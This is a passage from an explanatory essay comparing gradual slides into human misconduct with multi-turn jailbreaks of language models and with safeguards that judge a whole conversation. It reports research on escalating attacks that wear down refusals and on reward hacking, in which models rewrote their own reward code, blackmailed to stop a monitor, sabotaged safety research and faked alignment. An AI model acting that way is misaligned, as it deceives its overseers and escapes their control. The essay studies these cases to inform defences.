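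Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Only relaxing a limit resembles a slippery slope, because helping too early could happen in reply to a single ambiguous message.

A test on models from several developers found a much smaller effect. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected attacks that people had written for a public contest to get an AI agent at a simulated bank to make forbidden payments. He replayed the attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, sending either the last message alone or the full sequence. Sending the full sequence made one family of attacks far more successful but didn't help most others. Under one set of payment rules, one group of 103 related attempts produced 111 of the 113 forbidden payments in the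 full-sequence replays.

This design comes close to testing the same final request with and without a lead-up. However, the contestants wrote their messages in response to a different model's replies, and a recorded sequence can't adapt to a new model's answers, so the replays may underestimate what a live attacker could achieve. Contestants could also use any approach they liked, so many of the sequences probably didn't escalate gradually. Uchibeke works for the company behind the payment safeguard that the study evaluates, but the comparison between single messages and sequences doesn't depend on that safeguard.

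### Longer conversations

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed three models with publicly available weights through much longer exchanges. They started each conversation with one of two harmful requests, and a second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing it. Another program judged whether each reply was safe:

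| Model | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90–100% safe | 46–55% | 28–38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% safe | 43–61% | 22–44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85–100% safe | 38–52% | 15–36% |

The ranges span the results for the two requests. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, so chance explains little of the decline. But the study used only two harmful requests, so it can't show whether the pattern would hold for harmful requests in general.

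The decline seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that repeating a request barely helps. But the simulated user could change approach in response to the model, while Li and colleagues' testers only slightly reworded the request. The users in both cases made their aim clear from the start, so neither result concerns a gradual approach to a hidden goal. The long conversations show that persistence can reduce refusals even when the first request is harmful.

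### Whether the gap has narrowed

The gap shows no sign of narrowing across the Claude models in the table. Fable 5.1, the newest of them, handled slightly fewer conversations appropriately than its predecessors, though Anthropic considers the differences within the margin of error. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns earlier in conversations than previous models did about where a request was heading. This should help against escalation, but the child safety results don't show a clear benefit. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

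Comparing studies from different years can't show whether models have become more vulnerable to escalation. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested prompts in both single-turn and multi-turn form. The single-turn versions succeeded 21.0 percent of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1 percent, a much smaller gap than Li and colleagues found in 2026. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) avoids comparing published success rates directly because studies use different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

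The small average gap in 2024 also hid opposite effects in different models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent worked only over several turns and 8.3 percent only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, none worked only over several turns and a third worked only as a single prompt. A lead-up can therefore make a model less likely to comply, perhaps because the model has more chances to detect the aim of the request.

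Some tests use cases selected in ways that favor longer conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns increased, but it grouped conversations by how many turns a successful attack had needed. Conversations that have already succeeded once should succeed often when tested again. The benchmark also examined the gain in the categories where single prompts had succeeded least often. Some of those low rates would have been low by chance, so they would tend to rise in any second test.

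### How the results compare with those for people

People and models are most clearly alike in how their past behavior influences what they do next. Each time a model writes a reply, it receives the whole conversation as input, including its own earlier replies. Agreeing to one step therefore directly affects its next answer, much as people may grant a larger request to stay consistent with having granted a smaller one. Russinovich and colleagues attribute the method's success to models' tendency to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves.

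Salmani and Lewis provide some evidence that earlier messages also affect a model's replies. As their conversations went on, the judging program classified more of the simulated user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have improved. Salmani and Lewis point out, however, that the program can classify a message as safe even when the simulated user is still pursuing the original aim indirectly.

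A model can be consistent without having a self-image. With people, the foot-in-the-door technique can backfire when the same person immediately asks again. In the conversations with models, the same user makes every request without a pause, and compliance still rises. This suggests that continuing the conversation so far may be enough to make a model comply, without anything like the feeling of having already done a favor.

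These tests provide no evidence for the other explanations of human escalation. Nobody measured anything in a model that corresponds to fading discomfort. The models also gained nothing from complying, whereas lies in the coin-jar task grew only when the liar benefited. There is also no evidence of fatigue, in the sense of self-control that runs down. Models may handle long inputs less reliably than short ones, but that is a limitation in processing text. The condition with unrelated turns would show how much this limitation matters.

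People who approved inflated coin-jar estimates might not have noticed a problem, or might have noticed it and signed anyway. Likewise, a model might not recognize the last request as harmful in its new context, or might recognize the harm and comply anyway. To distinguish these cases, a tester could end some conversations by asking the model to judge the request instead of fulfilling it. If models usually judged the request harmful but complied when asked to fulfill it, better detection of harm would not solve the problem.

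Models are much easier to test than people. A participant who has been through the gradual condition can't go through the abrupt one without remembering the first. But a tester can reset a model to the same starting state, change one earlier reply and run the conversation again. The tester can also make the final request after the model has refused an earlier one, which the two-step bribery game did not allow.

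This control has a drawback. Sending a hundred requests to one model is more like asking one person a hundred questions than asking a hundred people one question each. The results can give a precise estimate for that model but little information about other models. Li and colleagues' comparison of direct and gradual requests covers only four models, all from 2024.

The effect sizes aren't comparable either. Li and colleagues' first experiment found increases of 39 to 62 points, far larger than the typical foot-in-the-door effect. But people who attack models design and refine their conversations to succeed, while psychologists usually made two fixed requests. A persistent fraudster who adapted to each answer might also get more people to comply than the psychologists did.

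### Training that rewards small cheats

Talking to a model leaves its internal parameters unchanged, so a bad conversation doesn't affect the next one. Training does change them, which makes it a closer parallel to misconduct that becomes habitual. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which scores behavior automatically and strengthens whatever scores well. A model is "reward hacking" when it scores well without doing the task, for example by passing a programming test without solving the problem.

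In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious opportunities to cheat for reward. Some models went further than anything the training had rewarded and rewrote the code that calculated their own reward. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they did so in fewer than 1 percent of cases, but neither retraining on honest behavior nor training to be harmless eliminated the problem. The review calls the evidence weak because the artificial series of tasks may not resemble ordinary training.

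This training experiment is the most like a slippery slope, because the opportunities to cheat grew step by step. To test whether the steps mattered, researchers would need to train a second model on the same tasks in random order and a third on only the most serious tasks. If all three models tampered with their rewards equally often, the cause would be learning to cheat rather than the gradual increase.

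In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied coding tasks that a model could cheat on. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their training. Jose and Stastny then repeated the basic experiment on Llama 3.3 70B.

Researchers gave a language model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with descriptions of ways to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. They then measured other misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misconduct scores rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

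The model's misconduct spread to new situations, but it didn't grow through increasingly large cheats. The study is therefore closer to the experiment in which financial controllers first broke a rule about company gifts than to the experiments with rising pay. The human and model results differ, since breaking the gift rule didn't make controllers expect more misreporting. However, the controllers made only one small decision, while the model received repeated rewards.

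When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same.

This fits self-perception theory, though it seems to contradict the idea that excuses lead to further wrongdoing. Permission, like payment for a favor, offers an outside reason for the act. Jose and Stastny similarly suggest that the model's original training text links reward hacking with broader bad conduct. Permission may let the model learn the cheat without also learning the broader bad conduct.

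They also tried to train the permission into the model beforehand, using about 56,000 artificial documents that portrayed reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model came to describe cheating favorably and approved more of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents (p = 0.008). A specific permission in the instructions limited the spread of misconduct, but training the model to approve of cheating in general increased it. Some of the increase came from the documents themselves, which raised misconduct on the monitoring test before the model had learned to cheat.

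Permission to cheat doesn't always help. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Satvik Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from it. Cheating also doesn't always spread to broader misconduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two models trained to reward hack scored 0 percent on the main measure of such misconduct, although the researchers concluded from further tests of deception that reward hacking causes some misaligned behavior.

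Learned cheating can also depend heavily on the situation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) added a sentence to the training instructions that pointed two small models toward a loophole, and both exploited it almost every time. When the sentence was removed, the cheating nearly vanished. A high rate of cheating in training therefore does not by itself show that a model has acquired a general habit, just as a student who overclaims on puzzles in a laboratory may never pad an expense report.

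## Fixed limits and judging the whole sequence

A check that compares each step only with the one before it can let any total change through. Suppose a reviewer accepts any figure up to 5 percent above the last approved one. After 15 approvals, the figure can be more than double its starting value, since 1.05¹⁵ is about 2.08. A stricter tolerance only slows the growth. At 1 percent per step, doubling takes 70 steps.

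Two defenses avoid this fault by comparing each step with a fixed reference point. A bright-line rule sets an easily checked limit that allows no case-by-case judgment. Cumulative judgment measures the total change from the starting point instead of the latest step alone. The two can lead to different conclusions when small wrongs add up. For example, ten thefts of $50 each stay within a limit of $100 per theft but total $500.

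### The case for a bright line

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving unreasonably fast. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do so in advance for a rule, while a court does so after the event for a standard. A rule costs more to create but is cheaper to follow and enforce, so rules are most worthwhile for conduct that happens often and in similar forms, such as claiming expenses.

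A fixed rule also helps against gradual change because nobody has to interpret it again at each step. An official deciding whether a gift is "reasonable" will probably think of the gifts that colleagues accepted last year, but a $50 limit doesn't depend on those gifts.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about how people try to control their own future behavior, observed that zero is easier to enforce than a flexible limit. A smoker can always argue for one more cigarette when the rule allows "a few," but knows that even one breaks a rule of not smoking at all.

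The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed a reason why such lines help. In his model, people value a delayed reward at its amount divided by one plus a multiple of the delay. If that multiple is 1 per day, a reward of 18 tomorrow is worth only 9 today, so a person offered 10 now or 18 tomorrow takes the 10. But if the same choice comes up every two days and the person expects to decide the same way each time, the totals favor waiting. Over three choices, taking the 10 is worth 10 + 3.3 + 2 = 15.3 and waiting for the 18 is worth 9 + 4.5 + 3 = 16.5, so the person waits.

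People can therefore resist a temptation by treating today's choice as a precedent for later ones. This stops working once they can call today an exception. A clear limit makes exceptions harder to invent. The theory applies best to people who would regret giving in. An executive who is content to profit from fraud has no such reason to keep a personal rule, though a clear limit may still help colleagues recognize the breach.

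### What fixed limits cost

Any fixed limit is partly arbitrary, since a $51 gift is morally no different from a $50 one, and it will also condemn some harmless conduct. In 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who can't tell whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In 1934, Justice Benjamin Cardozo limited that rule, pointing out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, because a train might arrive while the driver was walking back to the car.

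People can also stay just inside a limit they know about, as HealthSouth's accounting staff did with many of their false entries.

Limits can move, too, as when NASA waived its launch constraint on the O-rings flight after flight. If managers can raise a limit by 5 percent whenever someone reaches it, the limit offers no more protection than the step-by-step check. An organization could guard against this by counting its waivers and, after the third, requiring approval for any more from someone who granted none of the earlier ones and would judge them all together.

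### Counting an error over several years

US accounting guidance requires companies to measure an error both by the amount that arose in the current year and by the total now on the balance sheet. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that has overstated a liability by $20 a year for five years, each year judging the error too small to matter. In the fifth year, the error is $20 by the first method, which accountants call the "rollover" approach, and $100 by the second, the "iron curtain" approach.

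The bulletin gives no threshold, but suppose that errors above $50 matter to investors. Each year's error passes on its own, but the accumulated error fails in the third year, when it reaches $60, and is twice the limit by the fifth.

Before the bulletin, companies could use either method alone. According to the SEC, some companies that counted only each year's new error let the total grow until correcting it would have seriously distorted a single year's profit. Some of them then concluded that they should leave the error on the books forever.

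Another of the bulletin's examples shows that checking the total alone isn't enough either. A company records $110 of this year's sales in the previous year, and then $50 of next year's sales in this one. Its balance sheet is now wrong by only $50, but this year's revenue is too low by $60. If the limit were $55, only the single-year error would exceed it. The bulletin therefore tells companies to calculate both figures and correct their accounts if either is large enough to matter.

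Correcting an old error can create a new one. If the company in the first example removes the whole $100 this year, its balance sheet will be right, but this year's expenses will be $80 too low. If $80 is enough to mislead investors, the company has to correct the earlier years' accounts instead, even though the error was too small to matter in any of those years.

In the worked example, managers borrow sales from the following January. In the third year, profit is too high by 10.75 and the balance sheet is wrong by 15.75. With a limit of 15, the cumulative count reveals the problem that year, but the yearly count doesn't reveal it until the fourth year, when profit is too high by 17.34.

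The bulletin also required companies to disclose errors that they had previously left uncorrected. *Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* found that investors reacted negatively to these disclosures. The reaction was related to whether the current auditor had originally let the error pass and to how important the client was to the auditor. Investors may have seen the uncorrected errors as a sign that the auditor was lenient.

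None of this shows that the bulletin reduced misreporting. It can help only with errors that someone has already identified, so it would not have exposed HealthSouth's hidden entries. Under the bulletin, companies count errors cumulatively but still decide which ones matter by weighing all the relevant circumstances instead of applying a fixed limit.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories face a similar problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. No single part looks wrong, because measurements always vary a little. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations until they are too large to put down to chance. To detect increases, the inspector calculates

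*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *m* − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. Here *x*ₜ is the measurement at time *t*, and *m* is the normal average. The allowance *k* is the amount above normal that the inspector ignores each time. *S*ₜ is the running sum of whatever exceeds that allowance, and it starts at zero. Taking the larger of zero and the new sum prevents a run of low measurements from building up credit against later high ones.

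The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting *k* at half the shift the inspector wants to detect quickly. In its main example, *k* is half a standard deviation and *h* is five. Suppose an employee's monthly expenses normally average $100, with a standard deviation of $10. Then *m* = 100, *k* = 5 and *h* = 50, and a slow rise looks like this:

| Month | Expenses (*x*ₜ) | Change from last month | *x*ₜ − *m* − *k* | Running sum (*S*ₜ) |
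|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $102 | | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | $106 | +$4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | $110 | +$4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | $112 | +$2 | 7 | 13 |
| 5 | $116 | +$4 | 11 | 24 |
| 6 | $118 | +$2 | 13 | 37 |
| 7 | $121 | +$3 | 16 | 53 (alarm) |

No monthly change exceeds $4, and no claim reaches $130, the usual fixed limit of three standard deviations above normal. The running sum still raises an alarm in the seventh month. A sudden claim of $135, by contrast, breaks the fixed limit at once but brings the running sum to just 30, so the chart would raise an alarm only after a second such claim.

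The textbook gives the average number of measurements each method needs to detect a lasting change:

| Size of change, in standard deviations | Fixed limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

A fixed limit suits a sudden large temptation, but detecting a gradual series of small offenses takes a running total. Inspectors often use both. In bribery, for example, an official whose first offense is accepting a private vacation has no earlier offenses to add up, so only a limit on single gifts can catch it. Catching many small gifts, each within that limit, would require tracking their total value.

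False alarms also add up. Even at a rate of one per 465 measurements, a company that charted 1,000 employees' expenses every month could expect about two false alarms a month. Someone has to investigate these without treating the employees as thieves.

The chart works only if *m* stays fixed. If the company replaced *m* each month with the previous month's expenses, every change in the example would be smaller than the $5 allowance, and the running sum would stay at zero. NASA's reviews had this weakness, because each started from the damage accepted in the previous one.

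The allowance also leaves room for evasion. An employee who adds $4 to an honest $100 every month will rarely trigger an alarm on the chart, though the false claims come to $480 after ten years. Adding up known false claims would expose this, but an auditor who sees only the monthly figures can't tell $4 of padding from $4 of ordinary variation.

Some kinds of misconduct are hard to add up. Dollar amounts share a common scale, but it is unclear how an engineer should add soot behind one O-ring to erosion of another. The textbook's figures may also overstate how well the method works when the person being watched understands it, because that person, unlike a machine, can try to avoid the alarm.

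### Tests of honesty oaths

Experiments on preventing dishonesty have mostly given people a single temptation. The largest, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Participants earned an average of 49 pence by sorting numbers and then reported their income. A 35 percent tax on the reported amount went to the Red Cross, so someone with average earnings could gain about 17 pence by reporting nothing.

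The oaths included a plain promise to provide honest information and 20 variations. Some of the variations resemble a bright-line rule, and one mentions small wrongs adding up:

| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who underreported | People who reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% | 9.4% |
| Plain promise | 85.0% | 27.5% | 8.4% |
| Promise about reporting income from this task | 89.7% | 18.5% | 4.8% |
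| Misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Honesty is all-or-nothing | 86.6% | 24.6% | 7.1% |
| Small misreports add up across participants | 84.6% | 26.9% | 8.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased honest reporting compared with no oath. They included the specific promise, the statement that misreporting is forbidden and the all-or-nothing oath, but not the plain promise or the one about small misreports. None of the variations did significantly better than the plain promise once Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

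The all-or-nothing oath beat the oath about small misreports by only 2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.7 to 4.7. That is too little evidence to conclude that bright lines work and cumulative judgment doesn't. The oath about small misreports also asked people to think about misreports adding up across participants, not about their own adding up over time, so it didn't test the kind of cumulative judgment that matters for a slippery slope.

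In this task, the all-or-nothing oath didn't seem to push cheaters to the extreme, which is a worry with such rules because people who break them may see no reason to hold back any further. Among participants who underreported their income, 29 percent of those who had taken the oath reported no income at all, compared with 30 percent of those who had taken no oath.

Ariely was one of the study's many co-authors, but Zickfeld handled the data and analysis, and the data are public. Other research suggests that oaths have a small effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* pooled seven studies and found that an oath lowered the odds of dishonesty by about 21 percent. Committing to another person instead had no significant effect.

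It's unclear how long the effect of an oath lasts. People who took one just before reporting their income declared 87.4 percent of it on average, compared with 85.0 percent for those who took it before the sorting task, which lasted at most a few minutes. Zickfeld and colleagues consider this difference too small to be important, but say it raises the question of duration. A slide into fraud can take years, so an oath that employees sign on their first day may do little by the time the temptation is large.

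Each participant reported income only once, so the study had no gradual condition. The closest test of prevention under gradual temptation is still Welsh and colleagues' exercise in thinking about risks, which used neither a fixed limit nor a running total.

A more direct experiment could reuse the rising pay from Welsh and colleagues' study. In both the gradual and abrupt conditions, some participants would see a running total of everything they had claimed, others would see a clear statement that a single false claim breaks the rules, and the rest would see neither. If people accept large wrongs because they compare each one only with the last, the running total should reduce cheating mainly in the gradual condition. The statement should reduce cheating in both. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment.

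### Safeguards that judge a whole conversation

Researchers have tested cumulative judgment more directly on language models, because a program can judge either the latest message or the whole conversation so far. The problem also arises when users aren't trying to trick the model. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied users who gradually revealed signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse while asking for help with everyday tasks.

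They put the same five warning signs either in one message at the end of a 21-turn conversation or in five messages spread across it. Two experienced mental health support workers set the standard for a good response in each of nine scenarios. All six models met that standard less often when the signs were spread out:

| Model | All signs in one message | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
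| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations. One of them accepted a weaker response because the signs were spread out, and only in one scenario. But they were looking at the whole conversation to judge it, which is easier than noticing a pattern while helping someone cook dinner.

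Peart and colleagues judged only the models' final replies. A model that had suggested seeing a doctor at turn 11 might not repeat the advice at turn 21, so the figures may exaggerate the gap somewhat. The researchers also tested the models without the system prompts and safeguards that companies add to their products.

People make the same mistake when they assess incidents separately. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicides, in which practitioners in six cases said they might have judged the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. In some cases, the police had assessed only the reported incident. A British checklist for domestic abuse combines the two defenses by counting warning signs together and normally sending cases with 14 or more to a meeting of several agencies. Practitioners can also refer a case with a lower score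 if they are worried.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) presents a detector for conversations in which each message looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole does not. The detector tracks how far the conversation has moved from its starting point, how much sensitive information has accumulated and whether the model is refusing less often. Measuring distance from the start gives the detector a fixed reference, like *m* in the cumulative-sum chart.

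They trained it on artificial conversations and tested it on 972 conversations with messages written by people. It gave a harmful conversation a higher risk score than a harmless one about 92 percent of the time. Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose safety model, reached 99.7 percent on the same test, so tracking separate signals isn't necessarily better than having a capable model read the conversation.

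Mishra and colleagues also show how easily such a test can mislead. In an existing dataset, every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly. They made the conversations in their main tests equally long, but their detector still wrongly flagged 11.6 percent of ordinary conversations in one test and 20 percent in another.

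Other detectors make a similar trade-off. In *PsychoPass* (2026), a classifier that used the path of a conversation over six turns caught 72 percent of attacks, while a safety model that judged content caught 24 percent. But only 32 percent of the path-based classifier's alarms were correct, compared with about 43 percent of the safety model's.

An inaccurate classifier can help. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested classifiers for unsafe medical requests, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent on the first turn to 48.5 percent on the fourth. Warning labels based on its output still reduced unsafe answers on the fourth turn from 78.8 to 26.6 percent. A better classifier wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless single questions, but this one flagged 45 percent, and flagging that often will prevent some harm even if the classifier is bad at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

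Much lower rates are possible when the safeguard has a narrow purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older version judged the user's message and the model's reply separately. Attackers could hide a request in scattered fragments, or have the model answer in code words that made sense only to someone who had read the question. The new classifier judges each part of the reply in light of the conversation so far.

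Judging replies in context reduced refusals of real users' requests from 0.073 to 0.038 percent. Paid testers also found serious weaknesses about half as often, 2 in 226,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. With so few cases, though, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the new classifier about a quarter of the time. A later version that also uses the model's internal activity refused 0.05 percent of requests, and testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues didn't compare gradual attacks with sudden ones, so the results support judging replies in context but don't show how much it helps against escalation.

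The difference between false-alarm rates of 11.6 and 0.05 percent is larger in practice than it sounds. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 11.6 percent, it also flags about 11,600 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are correct. With a rate of 0.05 percent, it flags about 50 harmless ones, and nearly two-thirds of its alarms are correct.

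OpenAI has ChatGPT consider signs of danger from earlier conversations as well as the current one. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes about these signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90.

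OpenAI also found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make normal conversations noticeably worse, but it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate. GPT-5.5's poor results in Peart and colleagues' study don't contradict OpenAI's findings, because OpenAI focused on acute danger, while the support workers' scenarios didn't reach a crisis.

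When people have to check the alarms, the time they have available also affects where the limit goes. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot. At first, clinicians reviewed any conversation that an AI judge flagged in at least one of four runs. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so the researchers raised the requirement to three of four. That was a sensible response to the workload, but some conversations the clinicians would once have checked now passed without review. An organization that keeps raising its alarm threshold to match its staffing could drift toward missing real danger, so it should regularly check a random sample of the conversations it no longer flags. Clinicians in the study did check a random sample of 600 conversations, without knowing which ones the system had flagged.
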